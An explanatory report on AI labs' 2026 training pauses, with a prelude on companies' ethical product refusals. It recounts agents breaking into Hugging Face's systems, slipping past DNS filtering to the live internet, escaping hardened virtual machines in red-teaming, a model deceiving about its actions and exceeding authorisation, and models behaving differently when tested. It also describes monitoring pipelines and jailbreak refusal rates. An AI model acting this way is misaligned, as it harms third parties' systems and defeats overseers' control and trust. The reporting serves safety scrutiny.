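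Poor accuracy was a weak reason for a lasting refusal. Axon's original reason became less convincing as the software improved, and the company then decided for itself when the improvement was sufficient. The objection to emotion inference is more durable because a better camera doesn't show what an angry face means. The EU's ban on the practice at work and in education has also removed part of the market. IBM's reason remained convincing because the client had a good substitute and lost little.

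An objection to a capability's purpose should in theory last longest, because technical progress cannot answer it. But Google's pledge lasted less than seven years. Anthropic has kept its limits despite losing Pentagon business, though so far only for some months. A reason's strength evidently matters less when the company that gave it can withdraw it alone. Rivals offered nearly everything in the table, so these decisions seldom kept a capability from becoming available. Still, several companies held out while a rival was already selling the product, so competition does not always force a reversal.

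Ten cases can't show how often refusals last, because nobody knows how many there have been. Some of these decisions may have been commercial ones that the company described as ethical. The lending case is the most convincing example of an ethical refusal, since Google wanted that market. Other refusals never become public. The members who resigned from Axon's board revealed that the company had also withdrawn a tool for collecting data from social media, which they cited as an example of their influence. Their confidentiality agreements let them discuss products Axon had made public, but they had to keep secret the details of ideas it dropped before then. Outsiders may therefore know least about the board's most successful advice.

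## Frontier training that laboratories slowed or stopped in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each interrupted the training of their most capable models twice. These were much larger decisions than dropping a lending system or a Taser drone, because each company's business depends on its next general model. They were also less final, because both companies always meant to resume training.

### OpenAI's first halt

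In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face's systems. In response, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then reviewed the remaining work job by job to decide what could restart.

The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for good results. The tasks often involve running code, so a model that is good at hacking can do damage before anyone outside the company has used it.

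Separately, OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August, after a few days of internal tests, that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its new model, Astra. A model at that level can break into many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. The next day it announced that it was pausing all internal activity involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter controls, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access. Work that met the controls continued.

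Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that the Preparedness Framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at this threshold, and that the company had never paused development over safety before. OpenAI's statements attribute the decisions to the company and do not name a person or committee. Under the framework, OpenAI's leaders decide after hearing from the safety advisory group.

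By 18 August the two-week halt was over, but OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company said it would first train and test models at a smaller scale to study their behavior, check its safeguards and gather more evidence that the models were aligned, or acted as their developers intended. It did not say what results would be sufficient, so outsiders could not have judged when it had met this condition. OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August but kept some smaller experiments on hold.

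OpenAI said the stronger security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It gave a figure only for monitoring, which takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity being watched. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Before July, OpenAI had monitored only the work it considered riskiest.

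### How Astra reached customers

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating. Astra had scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and in the process found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a hardened web browser and ran commands on the computer running it.

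In the same announcement, OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release. The safeguards had to address both criminal use of Astra and attacks Astra might launch on its own. To limit criminal use, OpenAI had trained Astra to refuse more reliably. In tests that tried to trick the models into helping with forbidden cyber work, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of getting past the refusals, someone who tried eight times would have a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once. Astra's other safeguards, including software that screens for misuse and stricter treatment of risky accounts, should stop some of those people. The announcement gives no comparable figure for all the safeguards combined.

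To test whether Astra would misbehave on its own, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face break-in and placed tempting targets in the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards in customers' versions, went after the targets in 56% of tests, while Astra did so in none. This is a large improvement on the behaviour that caused the trouble in July, but the tests were simulated, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

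OpenAI had released Astra by 11 September, less than five weeks after it first said the model might be Critical. It initially limited the model's advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers, with a programme for defenders to follow. OpenAI had paused part of the work and improved its mitigations before the release, but it never declined to build the capability that had alarmed it.

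### The second halt, and a cancelled release

On 20 September, 23 days after the largest run restarted, another OpenAI agent got onto the internet during a training search task in which it was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the agent found a gap in the filtering of internet address lookups and used it to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI acknowledged that its safety case had assumed the model could not access the live internet.

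The company stopped that run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The pause would last until OpenAI had confirmed that the gap was closed and had done more red-teaming. This condition was clearer than August's because it specified a fault to repair, although it didn't specify how much red-teaming was required. ChatGPT and OpenAI's paid service for software developers kept running.

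北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, adds that OpenAI would not restart the affected run. It planned a new one with more alignment training, even though the abandoned run had already penalised this kind of escape. Abandoning a run is a bigger loss than pausing it, because the company loses the computing time it has already used. The wider pause covered all training of the most capable models, so it would also have stopped the large run that OpenAI had restarted in August.

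Three days after announcing the pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI describes a full safety case as an "aspirational north star", since nobody can yet make one as rigorous for an AI model as for an aircraft. A company that followed this rule would have to justify a run before spending most of the money on it. But reinforcement learning starts from a model the company has already pretrained, so the rule would come too late for a team questioning whether to train the model at all.

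OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed frontier training, about four weeks after the pause began. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company had barred internet access during frontier training. OpenAI had also set its strongest models to attack its defences. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the models escaped from hardened virtual machines (simulated computers meant to contain them), found new routes to the internet and communicated between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. These results make a stronger case for the pause than the original incident, because they show that the defences had more weaknesses than the one the agent found in September.

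In September OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, an updated version of its new model. OpenAI said the model was deceptive about its own actions and exceeded its authorisation. The decision concerned release, because OpenAI had already trained the model and found the failings in testing.

A review of proposals would not have caught these failings, because nobody proposes a project to make a model exceed its authorisation. Axios reported in November that some employees think certain unreleased models are unsafe to release. If the employees are right, the public depends on the developers to keep those models under control.

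### Anthropic's two interruptions

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic believed its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks.

Anthropic paused some AI training because of two incidents reported in late July, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic said the model still believed it was in a simulation after seeing evidence that it was connected to the live internet. The company cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters and built a system that blocks apparent escape attempts and ends the task. It also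 moved about 150 product engineers to security work, but this began in April and was not simply a response to the incidents.

Anthropic's second decision was to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment. Amodei announced the delay on 30 November. He said that no incident or credible concern about one had prompted it, and that Anthropic wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

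Anthropic's six-week delay is the only one of the year's interruptions that stopped a model before pretraining, when the company had no new weights to guard. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei may extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". That condition sets a date but no measure of progress, and Anthropic alone will judge whether the progress is satisfactory.

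At the same time, the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It also began a trial of its 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to help develop the next one. The wait restricts what Anthropic does with a capability after building it.

Nolan also reports that Anthropic had indefinitely moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Forecasters expect the six weeks to postpone dangerous capabilities by only a few days. The staff moves may matter more, because the people who changed jobs will still be working on safety after January.

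Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic therefore loses a good part of a typical lead by delaying.

### A common stopping point

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that developers agree on limits that none of them would cross alone. In an essay published on 22 November, he suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a pretrained model predicts text it has not seen. A company would not train past the first limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

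The calculation starts with the probability *p* that the model gave to each token that actually came next. The loss is the average of −ln *p* over all *N* tokens in the test:

loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_N) / *N*

*OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's own unpublished code, and that models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. A lower loss means better prediction. Pachocki, the chief scientist, expects more "transformative capabilities" between roughly 0.70 and 0.68, but says he does not know what they will be.

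| Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.7 | 37% |
| 0.76 (open mathematical problems) | 2.1 | 47% |
| 0.69 (middle of the expected window) | 2.0 | 50% |

Small changes in loss can evidently go with large changes in what a model can do. This makes the proposal attractive for by-product capabilities, because a safety team can object to training past a certain loss even when it cannot write a refusal for an ability that nobody has foreseen.

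Comparing companies is difficult, however. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic splits text into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 760. A model that divides the passage into 1,000 tokens has a loss of 0.76 per token, while one that divides it into 1,300 has a loss of about 0.58 and appears to have gone well past Pachocki's window. Measuring loss per character would fix this, but the companies would also need to test on the same text. Each currently uses its own private code, as Anthropic's Jared Kaplan noted when he published his company's figures on 4 December.

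Kaplan's other, more serious objection is that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning instead, which he thinks could be more dangerous. GPT-4o and o1, two older OpenAI models, both have a loss of about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 respectively on Anthropic's internal index of capability. The difference comes from training after pretraining. Both companies also associated reinforcement learning with their agents' misbehaviour in July.

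In his essay, Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity misses progress outside pretraining, and his proposal allows for "other measurements". Larsen and colleagues analysed a simple version, in which developers would not train a model with lower perplexity for at least a few months. They concluded that this would be good, though less good than other ways of slowing down. They worry that companies could game the limit. For example, someone could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z, and it would predict ordinary text so badly that its perplexity would remain high enough to be permitted. They still consider perplexity harder to game than a promise to write an adequate safety case.

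### The criteria the companies used

The companies' stated reasons correspond to only a few of the questions a safety team might ask about a proposal.

| Decision | Stated reason | Question it answers | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, reinforcement learning halt | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Is building or testing dangerous before release? | Two weeks, and until 28 August for the largest run |
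| OpenAI, Astra work without stronger controls | The model might be Critical | How severe is the worst harm, and could it happen before release? | It varied by job. Astra was on the market by 11 September |
| Anthropic, summer pause | Two incidents during testing | Is building or testing dangerous before release? | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, second halt | An agent reached the internet | Is building or testing dangerous before release? | About four weeks |
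| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Deception and exceeding authorisation | Is the residual risk acceptable? | Release cancelled |
| Anthropic, pretraining delay | Security and alignment were not yet good enough | Would the safeguards survive theft, and is the residual risk acceptable? | At least six weeks, until January |

Laboratories most often slowed or stopped training because of danger before release. None did so because of an unlawful purpose, a violation of rights or a safer way to get the same benefit. Those criteria suit a narrow product like the voice cloner better than a general model.

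Neither company declared a capability permanently off limits in any of these decisions. OpenAI confirmed that Astra had the cyber ability it feared and then sold the model with restrictions. Amodei came closest to proposing a prohibition when he called for a legal speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. In November, more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters wanted a ban.

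### Did the frameworks work?

OpenAI's handling of Astra is good evidence for frontier safety frameworks. The company wrote down a threshold years before any model reached it, acted when it could say only that Astra might have crossed it, and turned out to be right. Without a written rule, executives would have had to come up with a reason for restraint while customers waited. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* was more cautious at the time, and called commercial pressure the real test. OpenAI passed part of that test by delaying work on a valuable model, but the delay was short and ended in a release.

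The framework did much less to prevent the incidents that caused the other halts. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical and had no part in the Hugging Face break-in, so the models responsible were below the threshold that would have required a halt. In August OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Anthropic weakened its own framework in February by dropping its original pledge to pause, then voluntarily delayed training in November. The delay showed that a company can hold back when no rule requires it, although the company could also reverse that decision without breaking a rule.

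Critics who think the pauses were too short can point to the second incident, in September. OpenAI had spent August strengthening its defences, but Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, reports that those upgrades proved insufficient. However, this incident was less serious than the first, and the new monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, which reached a reviewer about three minutes later. The August work had improved detection more than containment, so a longer first pause might have helped if OpenAI had used it to attack its own defences as thoroughly as it did in October.

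Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards non-profit, called the summer's pauses a good first step, but told Fortune that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than decisions that each company makes as it goes along. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, disagrees more deeply with Anthropic. He thinks that even the best safety practices the company hopes to spread are "woefully inadequate", so rivals who copy them while racing to keep up have not gained much safety. He accepts that Anthropic sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when doing so hurts the company.

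Others suspect the announcements served commercial ends. Anthropic completed a record $81 billion stock market listing on 19 November and announced its delay 11 days later. Its shares opened about 7% higher. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether the company had simply finished pretraining one group of models and would spend the six weeks on later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. When Altman told staff in September that he was open to coordinating a slowdown with rivals, OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*).

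A pause can be sincere even if the company benefits commercially. Investors may reasonably prefer a company that is less likely to cause a disaster, and Anthropic could not have known that its shares would rise. OpenAI abandoned a training run, and Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman later wrote that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost". That pause is harder to explain as publicity because it drew attention to the company's second security failure. Anthropic's six-week delay is easier to doubt because outsiders can't compare it with the schedule the company would otherwise have followed.

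An evaluator with access to Anthropic's plans and computing records could make that comparison by checking when the company had originally meant to begin pretraining, and whether the chips reserved for it were idle or being used for safety work or other training. Kaplan's reply to Pachocki included a role for evaluators inside the laboratories, but according to The Rupture Brief, neither OpenAI essay did.
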